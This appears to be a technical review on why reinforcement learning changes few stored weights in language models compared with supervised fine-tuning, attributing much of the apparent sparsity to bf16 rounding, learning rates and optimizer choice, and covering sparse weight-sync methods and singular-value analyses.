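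The tolerance hardly matters for DeepSeekMath but matters a lot for Math-Shepherd, where more than a quarter of all parameters moved by less than 0.00001. A larger threshold reduces the number of weights counted as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its tensor. In a tensor with a standard deviation of 0.02, that is 0.0002, or 20 times the tolerance of Mukherjee and colleagues. After 200 steps of RL on all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model, no weight had moved that far. Any statement about the size of the changed subnetwork therefore needs to specify a threshold.

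In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted unchanged parameters in 13 other pairs of public checkpoints. Between 46.5% and 85.7% stayed unchanged after RL, compared with 2.3% to 60.4% after SFT, although the 2.3% is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba made by continued pretraining. The two ranges overlap, so the count alone cannot show which kind of training a model went through.

Two RL runs from the same starting model can change very different numbers of parameters. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, examined two models that different teams had trained with GRPO from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Training left 77.9% of the parameters unchanged in DeepScaleR but only 34.7% in JustRL. JustRL's relative change was about seven times as large, though still only 0.5%.

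### Changes in nearly every matrix

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the few weights RL changes are spread across the model's layers, with nearly all weight matrices containing a similar share of them. The exception is the normalization weights, almost none of which change. *Sparsity Curse* reports the same exception and adds that RL rarely changes the embedding matrix or the output head. SFT does change the output head considerably.

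The differences between the matrices before and after RL also have almost full rank. Even sparse changes can produce full rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and changing only 4,096 of them, one in each row and column, is enough to give the difference full rank. If RL changes 20% of the entries, each row contains about 800 changed weights, and if those changes are scattered irregularly, the difference will almost always have full rank. We can therefore infer little about how RL works from the high rank, but it does mean that a low-rank LoRA matrix cannot reproduce the difference exactly.

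### Retraining only the changed weights

To find out whether the changed weights are enough on their own, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the starting model in the usual way, with every weight free to move.
2. Compare the result with the starting model and build a mask, which has a 1 for each weight that changed and a 0 for each that did not.
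3. Return to the starting model and train it again, but multiply each weight's gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment that training calls for) by its mask value. Weights with a 0 never move.

They did this once with DPO, training a Tulu 3 8B model for one pass over a preference dataset, and once with PRIME, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 15 passes over two sets of mathematics problems. In both cases, the model from the masked run matched the test accuracy of the fully trained one. The two models also agreed to within 0.00001 on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

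Those percentages include the frozen weights, which agree because they barely moved in the full run and could not move in the masked one. If the full runs left as many weights unchanged as the public checkpoints did (81.4% for DPO and 77.0% for PRIME), then 12.6 of the remaining 18.6 percentage points agree for DPO, and 13.5 of the remaining 23.0 for PRIME. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the trained weights in the DPO run and three-fifths in the PRIME run ended up with nearly the same values in both runs, which is still a close match but well below the overall figure of 94.0% for DPO.

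The experiment also lacks a control with a random mask of the same size, which would test whether it matters which weights are in the mask. Yu and colleagues included this control in a study of on-policy distillation, in which a small student model generates answers and a stronger teacher model provides its own probabilities for every token. The table shows each run's best score, on competition mathematics for a language model and on geometry problems for a model that also accepts images.

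| Weights free to move | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| Those that changed in the full run | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| Equally many at random | 32.9% | 52.3% |

The mask from the full run did better than the random one in both settings, so the choice of weights made some difference. But the language model started at about 27%, so the random mask still gave it roughly 70% of the improvement. Yu and colleagues tried only one random mask per setting, with the learning rate they had used for the full run. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, matched full RL by training a random 1% of the weights with learning rates a hundred times higher than in full training. The weights changed in the full run are therefore sufficient, but other sets of weights apparently can be too.

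The masked run saves no computation by itself, because the mask is available only after the full training is complete. Masking could save computation if a mask from one run worked for another, which depends on how similar the sets of changed parameters are from run to run.

### Overlap between separate runs

Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs by calculating what share of the weights changed in each run had also changed in the other. Chance alone produces some overlap. If the second run changed a random 36.7% of all weights, it would change about 36.7% of the weights that the first run changed.

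| What differed between the runs | Run | Changed weights shared with the other run | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | First seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| | Second seed | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | Tulu data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| | PRIME data | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | DPO | 59.1% | 23.0% |
| | PRIME | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The overlap is 1.6 to 2.6 times what chance would give, but it is far from complete. Two DPO runs that differ only in the random seed share about 60% of the weights they change. A mask from one run would therefore miss many of the weights that another run changes.

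Yu and colleagues found that the sets of changed weights overlapped 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as expected by chance when they compared distillation with RL, one teacher with another, and one dataset with another. However, in *Sparsity Curse*, the weight changes of two RL models with the same starting point were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, so the runs must have moved many of their shared weights in unrelated directions. The bf16 format could also cause some of the overlap. Its steps are finer near zero, which makes changes to small weights more likely to register, and every run from the same model begins with the same small weights.

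### The search for a cause

RL leaves most weights unchanged even without the safeguards that many recipes use to keep the model close to its starting point. Two such safeguards are KL regularization, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's output probabilities drift too far, and gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO and found that 69.8% of weights were unchanged with both safeguards and 68.8% without them. SimPO, which has no KL term, also leaves most weights unchanged. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT stage before RL.

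Longer training changes more weights. Over 21 checkpoints from the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and then levelled off at about 80%. In *Sparsity Curse*, this share also fell during the PPO training of two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 4 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as many as PRIME, but 86.0% of its weights stayed the same. Training length alone therefore cannot explain the differences between models.

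The PRIME checkpoints also show that training keeps changing the same weights. On average, about 7% of the weights differed between one checkpoint and the next. By the end, only about 20% differed from the starting model, and at most another 8.5% had changed and then returned to their starting values. If each interval had changed an independent random 7%, more than three-quarters of all weights would have changed at least once. Over a single step of RL, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights keep exactly the same stored value.

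Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the main cause is in-distribution data, meaning answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. In SFT, the gradient for each token depends on how far the probability of the correct token falls short of 100%. The shortfall is 10 percentage points if the model gives that token 90% and 99 points if it gives it 1%, so unfamiliar answers produce much larger gradients. RL trains on answers that the model has just produced, and most of these already have a high probability.

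To test this, they looked for SFT on familiar answers and preference training on unfamiliar ones:

| Method | Data | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers (rejection sampling) | Familiar | 91.2% |
| The same in repeated rounds (RAFT++) | Familiar | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT | Familiar | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers, two models | Unfamiliar | 6.8% and 7.7% |

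The share of weights that change varies more with the training data than with the training method, so RL is not the only method that can leave most weights unchanged. The evidence that familiar data is the cause is weaker, because several of these models are public checkpoints whose developers used different recipes. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that a fully controlled comparison was too expensive and that several factors may interact.

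### Learning rate and optimizer

The proposed mechanism also has a problem, because small gradients alone should not produce small weight changes under AdamW, the optimizer most developers use. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient became ten times smaller, the top and bottom of that fraction would both shrink tenfold, and the weight would move just as far.

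Weights move less in RL than in SFT even when the learning rate is the same. This may be because gradients in RL keep changing direction and so cancel out in Adam's running average. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, meaning the gradients kept pointing the same way, and −0.007 in RL, meaning each gradient's direction was almost unrelated to those before it.

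But the learning rates are usually very different. With AdamW, the learning rate is roughly the most a weight can move in one step. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) collects the rates for several of the public checkpoints in the original comparison. Dividing the tolerance of 0.00001 by each rate gives the fewest steps a weight would need to count as changed.

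| Training stage | Learning rate | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 SFT | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Tulu-3-8B SFT | 0.000005 | 2 |
| DeepSeekMath and Math-Shepherd RL | 0.000001 | 10 |
| PRIME | 0.0000005 | 20 |

A weight could cross the threshold in a single step during Eurus-2's SFT stage, but needed at least 20 steps in the same direction during the later PRIME stage. If the steps pointed in random directions, a weight's distance from its starting value would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. PRIME ran for fewer than 400 steps, so a typical weight would have moved by at most about 20 × 0.0000005, which equals the threshold. By this rough estimate, a learning rate this low could leave a large share of the weights unchanged whatever the training data.

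Piskorz and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other by distilling Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-1B students. The student learned from its own answers in some runs and from the teacher's in others. They also varied the learning rate and the formula for comparing the two models' probabilities, but kept everything else the same, including the 150 training steps. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001.

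Between 85.3% and 89.6% of the weights stayed unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 51.9% to 60.0% did at five times that rate. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers made much less difference. In every matched pair, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own, which is the opposite of what the in-distribution explanation would predict.

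The experiment does not fully refute that explanation. In distillation, the gradient depends on the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, which can be large even on an answer the student wrote. In rejection sampling, the student's own answer is the target, so there is less to correct. The students were also small, and most of their answers were only about a hundred tokens long.

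The learning rate also makes another apparent confirmation harder to interpret, this one from Yu and colleagues, who trained the same student with the same teacher in two ways. On-policy distillation left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on answers the teacher had written in advance left only 26.6% unchanged. But the SFT run used ten times the learning rate and made three passes over the data instead of one, and either difference would tend to change more weights.

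The optimizer also affects how many weights RL changes. *Do We Need Adam?* replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate without rescaling it for each weight. SGD needed a much higher learning rate, but after RL on mathematics problems Qwen3-8B scored about the same on average, 55.8% compared with 55.6% with AdamW. The share of weights left unchanged rose from 91.3% with AdamW to 99.99% with SGD. The weight difference also had lower rank. About 26% of the possible directions accounted for 99% of its squared size in SGD runs, compared with about 88% in AdamW runs. The earlier figures for sparsity and rank therefore apply to RL with AdamW, and other optimizers can give very different ones.

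PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a single PPO run with AdamW changed about 12% of the weights in the Qwen3-8B model but 61% of those in its critic. The critic has a different training objective but learns from the same sampled answers, so training on answers sampled from the current model is evidently not enough to keep most of a network's weights unchanged.

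The learning rate has the best experimental support of these possible causes. Familiar data may well contribute, most likely by making successive gradients less consistent, but no one has yet compared SFT and RL on the same model with the same learning rate and number of steps.

### From one stage to the whole of post-training

Most of the RL figures cover only the last part of the training that turns a base model into an instruct model. In Tulu-3-8B, DPO left 81.4% of the parameters unchanged, but the SFT stage before it left only 6.8% unchanged. Unless many weights happened to return to their original values, at least nine in ten differ between the base model and the final one.

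DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no SFT stage, so its 86.0% covers the whole change from the base model to a model that reasons at length. Most of a model's stored weights can therefore stay the same even when its behaviour changes a lot.

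## How much of the unchanged share is rounding

Reinforcement learning moves almost every weight, but it moves most of them too little to change their bf16 values. In that sense, rounding accounts for nearly all of the unchanged share. But bf16 also rounds the weights in SFT, so rounding alone cannot explain why SFT changes so many more of them. SFT changes more because it moves the weights further. How far a method moves them depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and whether successive steps point the same way.

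### How a small step disappears

Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.000122 apart. Suppose a training step adds 0.000003 to a weight of that size, a typical amount in RL. The closest bf16 value is still the one the weight started from, so the stored weight stays the same. It changes only when the exact value passes the midpoint to the next bf16 value, 0.000061 away. That takes about 20 steps in the same direction, or about 400 if the steps point in random directions and partly cancel.

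Whether those steps add up depends on the training program. If it keeps 32-bit master weights, the steps accumulate in them, and after about 20 steps the bf16 copy jumps by the full 0.000122. If it updates the bf16 weights directly, rounding removes each step before the next one, so the weight would not move even after a million steps. Singh reports that fine-tuning robot-control models without a 32-bit master copy erases most updates.

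Stochastic rounding avoids this loss without a second copy of the weights. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result equal the unrounded value. In the example, the weight would have about a 2.5% chance of moving by 0.000122 at each step.

### Dense gradients and sparse stored changes

Miahi and Belilovsky compared the gradients with the changes in the stored weights of five instruct models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. They trained each model with GRPO on 7,000 mathematics problems for 400 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but between 98.9% and 99.4% kept the same bf16 value. A lack of gradients therefore can't explain why RL leaves so many weights unchanged.

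*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured the weights of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model before and after rounding. In a GRPO run, only 0.54% of the 32-bit master weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The sparsity appeared when the program converted them to bf16, and the same happened in four other RL setups. The unchanged share was smaller in the finer fp16 format and larger in an 8-bit one.

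Miahi and Belilovsky explain the size of the effect by working out how far the Adam optimizer can move a weight in one step. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how much of Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient carries over to the next step. If η is the learning rate and β₂ is larger than β₁, as it normally is, then after many steps:

largest possible step ≤ η × √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

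With the common defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the limit on a step is 10η. Many developers of large models set β₂ to 0.95, which lowers the limit to 1.41η. A step can exceed η when large gradients follow small ones, because the average of squared gradients reacts more slowly than the average of gradients. Even an artificial sequence of 100,000 tiny gradients followed by large ones produced a step of only 6.57η. The step is exactly η when the gradient is constant and smaller when the gradient keeps changing sign.

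An update can change a stored weight w in one step only if it covers at least half the distance to the next bf16 value. Half that distance is at most |w|/256, so a step of size η is usually too small to change a weight with magnitude above 256η, or about 0.00077 in these runs. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models are above that threshold. The observed share of unchanged weights is even higher because many gradients partly cancel.

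In direct bf16 training, without master weights or stochastic rounding, even a step of 10η cannot change a weight above about 0.0078. The median weight in each of the five models is at least 0.0098, so more than half of each model's weights could never change, whatever the training data.

Master weights make little difference over a single step. When Miahi and Belilovsky repeated the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with them, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values still stayed the same at each step. Master weights matter over a whole run because they let small updates add up.

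### Training with finer numbers or larger steps

If rounding hides the changes, they should appear when the model trains in a more precise format. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this while studying why RL makes models forget less than SFT does. Most of its experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. RL in bf16 gave sparse updates, but the same training in float32, a 32-bit format, gave updates with no sparsity and models that performed identically. The paper reports this in one sentence and gives no figures.

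Float32 values are 65,536 times closer together than bf16 values, so near 0.02 a change of 0.000000001 is enough to alter the stored number. The float32 result therefore shows that almost every weight changes, but many of the changes could be far too small to affect the model. The equal performance is more informative, because it suggests that the rounding did not hurt the model's performance on these tasks.

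Larger steps should also reveal more of the changes. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL and found that most of the sparsity disappeared, though they don't report the rate or the resulting share. Miahi and Belilovsky tried rates from 0.0000005 to 0.000005. The share of unchanged weights fell steadily as the rate rose, but even at the highest rate more than 97% of weights had the same value 32 steps later. Rates much above 0.000005 made RL unstable, which limits how much developers can reduce the sparsity this way.

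In each run, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights meanwhile fell from almost 100% to about 98%, as expected. It then climbed back to between 99% and 99.5% while the learning rate stayed constant, so the learning rate is not the only influence. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's two averages, which are still settling early in training and temporarily allow larger steps.

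In another experiment, the model was trained on answers written by an earlier version of itself, from up to 32 steps before. This lowered the share of unchanged weights from about 99.4% to 98.7%. The small drop gives little support to the idea that RL updates are sparse because the model trains on answers it is already likely to produce. But this is a weak test, since the model is still likely to produce the answers it gave 32 steps earlier.

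### How the counting rule changes the result

The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used is a second source of apparent sparsity, because it treats small changes to weights below about 0.002 as no change. For example, a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of more than a hundred bf16 steps, and still count as unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues therefore counted again using their relative rule, which detects any change in a stored bf16 value, on 12 models trained with RL and three trained with SFT. The table shows eight of these models.

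| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RL | 68.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RL | 45.5% |
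| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | RL | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

Across all the models, RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The two UniReason models are the most useful comparison because they start from the same base and perform about equally well on mathematics. In that pair, RL left more than three times as many weights unchanged as SFT did. The gap between the methods therefore remains under the stricter count, but RL changed more than half of the weights in several models.

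*Sparsity Curse* (Wu et al.) applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models and found 77.4% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, compared with 53.8% under the relative rule, and 70.3% in DeepCoder, compared with 45.5%. The choice of rule therefore determines whether about a quarter of each model's weights count as unchanged.

Small weights may not explain all of that difference. If both models are in bf16, the two rules can disagree only about weights below roughly 0.002, so at least 24% of the weights would have to be that small. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, only about 5% to 12% are. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B may have more small weights than those models, or one of the compared files may have held 32-bit values. In the second case, the relative rule would count a weight that had moved by 0.15% as changed, even though rounding to bf16 would hide the move. Converting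 all the copies to bf16 before counting would settle the question.

### Learning rates and the gap between RL and SFT

Since the same rounding applies to both methods, the gap between them must come from how far the weights move. A simple calculation shows how much the learning rate could contribute. It uses a model whose weights form a bell curve around zero with a median absolute value of 0.0099, as in Qwen2.5-7B. Every weight moves by exactly the learning rate at each step, and the total is kept in 32-bit master weights and rounded to bf16 at the end.

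| Steps | Learning rate | Direction of the steps | Typical distance moved | Unchanged in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.000001 | Random | 0.000017 | 74% |
| 300 | 0.000005 | Random | 0.000087 | 28% |
| 300 | 0.00002 | Random | 0.00035 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.000001 | Random | 0.000055 | 41% |
| 300 | 0.000001 | Always the same | 0.0003 | 0% |

Every weight changes in this calculation, but after 300 steps at a typical RL learning rate, 74% still appear unchanged. At a rate 20 times higher, which is common in SFT, the share falls to 8%. After 3,000 steps at the RL rate, it is 41%. All three figures are within the ranges that Zhu and colleagues measured. The 41% is close to the 38.4% and 36.3% they found for the two NV-ProRL models, which had unusually long RL training. That match may be partly luck, because the real models have different weight sizes and learning rates.

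The actual learning rates fit this explanation in most cases. For the public checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, Piskorz and colleagues list SFT rates 2 to 40 times as high as most of the RL and preference-training rates. Their distillation runs also point to the learning rate.

The learning rate alone can't explain why so few weights stayed unchanged in the Tulu 3 SFT model with 70 billion weights. Its rate of 0.000002 was only twice that of DeepSeekMath's RL stage, but SFT left at most 15% of the model's weights unchanged, compared with 68.5% for DeepSeekMath. The SFT stage probably had many more steps, in more consistent directions.

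In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), SFT moved the weights much further than RL, even though both used the same learning rate and made one pass over the same amount of data. This is more direct evidence that something besides the learning rate affects how far the weights move. The reason could be that successive gradients point in far more consistent directions in SFT than in RL. Over 300 steps, a weight that always moves in the same direction ends up about 17 times as far from where it started as one that moves at random. In the table, this has about the same effect as a learning rate 17 times higher.

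In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the weight difference had an average norm of 7.4 after SFT and 0.03 after RL, a ratio of about 250. About 93% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001 in SFT and about 20% in RL. The 250-fold difference in norm is well above the 2- to 40-fold differences in learning rate that Piskorz and colleagues list. If the learning rates in this experiment differed by a similar factor, other causes must have contributed at least another factor of six.

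Lower learning rates therefore probably explain much of the gap in published checkpoints, and SFT's longer and more consistent training probably explains much of the rest. Measuring each contribution would require training the same model with both methods, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, and counting the changes in both 32-bit and bf16 weights.

### The objection that rounding is not the cause

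Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes RL updates look sparse, but argue that it is not the full explanation. VERL, the training software they used, stores the optimizer's values and accumulates gradients in 32 bits, so small steps are not lost. They argue that if a weight still looks unchanged after hundreds of steps, RL must have consistently made only small changes to it. In their view, RL concentrates its larger changes in particular regions of each model, and rounding makes this pattern visible by hiding the small changes elsewhere.

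The argument about 32-bit accumulation is weaker than it looks, because accumulation moves a weight to the next bf16 value only if its steps add up, and steps in random directions mostly cancel. In the first row of the table above, which assumes full 32-bit accumulation and no preference for any region, 74% of the weights still appear unchanged. A low learning rate and inconsistent gradients are enough to produce that much sparsity.

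Their stronger evidence is that separate RL runs from the same model change many of the same weights, although rounding could also cause some of this overlap. Counting the unchanged weights can't show whether RL tends to change certain regions for reasons other than rounding, because the count doesn't include where the changes are.

### When rounding changes what the model learns

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) show in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that rounding can affect how a model should be trained as well as the count of unchanged weights, although performance was identical in Shenfeld's test. They looked for a way to choose the learning rate with less compute, by testing several rates on only the last layer or last few layers of a model and then scaling the best one for training all the layers.

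The best learning rate was proportional to 1/k with 32-bit master weights and to 1/√k with direct bf16 updates, where k is the number of layers being trained. Someone who found the best rate for training only the last layer of a 16-layer model would therefore divide it by 16 in the first case and by 4 in the second to train all the layers.

The paper explains the difference by how much each step improves the model. With master weights, the improvement is roughly proportional to k × η, where η is the learning rate, because every layer contributes and larger steps help more. To keep the improvement constant, η must be proportional to 1/k. With direct bf16 updates, a lower learning rate makes each step smaller and also reduces the share of weights that change at all. Over the relevant range that share is roughly proportional to η, so the improvement is proportional to k × η², and keeping it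 constant requires η to be proportional to 1/√k.

Chen and colleagues tested the rules with SFT and DPO on models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and with RL on a model with 8 billion. Direct fp16 updates followed the same rule as bf16. In their theory, stochastic rounding should restore the 1/k rule because it makes the average update correct, and their experiments confirmed this. Training directly in bf16 may therefore require a higher learning rate to make up for the steps that rounding removes. With master weights, the same sparsity in the stored model does not mean that training has lost those steps.

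### Sending only the weights that changed

The effect has a practical use in large RL systems, which usually split the work between two groups of computers. Trainers update the weights, and inference workers generate the answers to train on. The workers repeatedly need the new weights, and a full bf16 copy of a model with 7 billion weights is 14 gigabytes. About 99% of the values are the same as in the previous copy, so most of a full transfer is unnecessary.

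Miahi and Belilovsky built a method called PULSESync that sends only the changes:

1. The trainer converts its new weights to bf16 and compares them with the previous bf16 copy.
2. For each weight that differs, it records the position and the new value.
3. It stores the gaps between positions, which are smaller numbers than the positions themselves, and compresses the result.
4. The worker writes the new values into its own copy and uses a checksum to confirm that the result is identical to the trainer's.

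Sending new values instead of differences prevents small arithmetic errors from building up over many updates. The workers compute in bf16 anyway, so they generate answers with exactly the same weights as if they had received the full copy.

In a test over the public internet, PULSESync sent the weight updates for two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights during training, one on mathematics and one on programming. The average update was 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller than the full model. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks, and every transfer passed the checksum. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that, for a model of this size, PULSESync lowers the connection speed needed to keep the processors busy 90% of the time from 20 gigabits per second to 0.2.

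Trainers that work in parallel also have to exchange their updates, but here they cannot discard the small changes. A related method, PULSELoCo, sends only the changes large enough to alter a bf16 value. Each trainer keeps the rest in a buffer and adds them to its next update, so they build up until they are large enough to send. In tests on four models, each trainer sent 3.6% to 5.2% of the values per round. Some runs learned more slowly at first, while the small changes were building up in the buffer, but by the end they performed about as well as runs that exchanged everything.

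## Where in the weight matrices the changes lie

Reinforcement learning (RL) leaves the singular values and strongest directions of a model's weight matrices almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning often changes them more. Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with a theory that the pretrained weights steer RL away from those directions. They prove that small steps have small effects, but not that the pretrained weights steer RL in this way, and rounding could produce much of the evidence that they do.

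### From a small KL divergence to a small weight change

The theory starts from the fact that RL trains on answers the model has just written. RL shifts probability between answers the model already gives, so a single step should not change its behaviour much. To make this precise, Zhu and colleagues describe an idealized step:

1. Multiply the probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.
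2. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a target that favours high-reward answers.
3. Fit the model to the target as closely as possible.

If the target is close to the current model, the new model's KL divergence from the old one is provably at most about as large as the target's.

Some RL recipes have no KL penalty and rely on clipping, which stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change exceeds a set percentage. For these recipes, the proof assumes that no probability leaves the permitted range, but clipping only removes the reward for going further. The limit also applies to each step separately, so changes can add up over many steps. In a run without a KL penalty, the measured divergence rose steadily.

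The next part turns this limit on behaviour into a limit on the weights. Let Δ be the list of all weight changes in one step. For small steps, the KL divergence is about ½ × ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the output probabilities respond when the weights move in a given direction. A direction with a strong response has high curvature. If the divergence is at most K, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction the step can take, then, up to a correction that vanishes for small K:

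‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

With K = 0.0001 and μ = 1, the weights can move by at most 0.014. If μ is 0.0001, the limit is 1.4, a hundred times as large. Zhu and colleagues assume that μ is above zero but don't measure it. μ cannot be above zero in every direction, because some weight changes have no effect on the output, such as the rescaling of normalization weights in Wang's control experiment. An SFT step with the same KL divergence has the same limit, so the inequality isn't specific to RL.

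### From a small change to a steered one

Standard results from matrix theory then limit what a small change can do to a single matrix. If D is the change and ‖D‖₂ is its largest singular value, no singular value of the matrix can change by more than ‖D‖₂. The directions that belong to the k largest singular values can rotate only by an angle θ for which:

sin θ ≤ ‖D‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Here σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. If the gap between them is 1 and ‖D‖₂ is 0.05, the rotation is at most 2.9 degrees. If the gap is 0.01 and ‖D‖₂ is the same, the formula sets no limit. These results hold for any small change, including random noise.

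Zhu and colleagues also argue that a step with a limited KL divergence will favour low-curvature directions, because it can go further in them. By the formula above, a step can go ten times as far in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. But a limit on distance does not push training towards the directions where it allows longer steps. The Fisher information is also the average of the squared gradients of the model's log-probabilities, so gradients in RL tend to be larger in high-curvature directions, which would favour those directions instead.

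Measuring curvature directly takes too much computation in models that write long answers, so Zhu and colleagues use "principal weights" as a proxy. They find these weights by rebuilding a matrix from only its strongest directions and selecting the positions with the largest values. In an earlier study, altering these weights sharply reduced a model's reasoning performance.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
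|---|---|---|
| Each RL step has a small KL divergence | Proved | An idealized step towards a nearby target |
| A small KL divergence means a small weight change | Proved | Curvature of at least μ in every direction of the step |
| A small weight change barely moves the singular values or well-separated principal directions | Proved | Matrix theory that applies to any small change |
| The pretrained matrix steers RL away from its strongest directions | Conjectured | Experiments with principal weights as a proxy for curvature |

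The paper's subtitle, which states that RLVR "provably learns off the principals", therefore goes further than its proofs.

### Singular values before and after training

Zhu and colleagues compared RL and SFT in three settings: Qwen3-8B-Base, which went through SFT and then RL; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had more than 3,000 steps of RL; and Qwen3-14B-Base, which one team trained once with each method, reaching similar mathematics scores. In all three, RL left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. RL had equally small effects in six models trained to act as agents and in two trained on preferences.

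Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured 29 training stages in 12 post-training chains, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. For each stage, they recorded the largest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value. This change was below 0.04% in every stage that followed SFT, and below 0.3% in SFT runs with a relative weight change under 4%. It reached 8.6% in the SFT run that changed the weights most, by 29%. The size of the update therefore seems to matter more than the method. In chains with both SFT and a later RL or preference stage, the weight change from the later stage was only 0.4% to 17% as large as the total change.

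One RL model, a web research agent, had a larger shift of 1.29%. Qi and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-8B-Base, but Zhu and colleagues list the post-trained Qwen3-8B as its starting point. If Zhu and colleagues are correct, the figure also includes changes from Alibaba's post-training.

Testing whether RL actively preserves singular values requires comparing its updates with random updates of the same norm. A 1,536 × 1,536 matrix has about 2.4 million entries but only 1,536 singular values. When a small random update is applied, changes to the singular values account for about 1/1,536 of its squared norm, or 2.6% of its norm. Nearly all of the update rotates the singular vectors instead, because there are far more ways to rotate them than to change the singular values.

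*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author as the theory, made this comparison for the long RL run on the 1.5B model. The change in the singular values was about 3% as large as the whole update. On a scale where a random update scores 1, the average for each type of matrix was between 1.02 and 1.35, so RL showed no tendency to preserve singular values. The SFT stage before it scored between 89 and 1,364, which means SFT changed the singular values far more than a random update would.

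However, that SFT stage is an extreme case. It trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on answers from the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. Qi and colleagues found that it put a larger share of its update into singular values than any other SFT stage they studied. Ordinary SFT may be much closer to the random level. The comparison also covers only singular values, so RL could still avoid the principal directions.

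### Which positions change

The positions of the changed weights are more direct evidence for steering. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed fewer of the principal weights, and more of the weights closest to zero, than chance would predict. Most of the principal weights that did change had small stored values.

Different teams trained five RL models from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms, but in one middle layer the runs changed many of the same weights. The number of weights that both runs in a pair changed, divided by the number that at least one changed, was between 0.55 and 0.60 for the layer's seven matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed bands along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix. In a separate run, similar bands had appeared by step 240 and were still in the same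 places at step 1,200.

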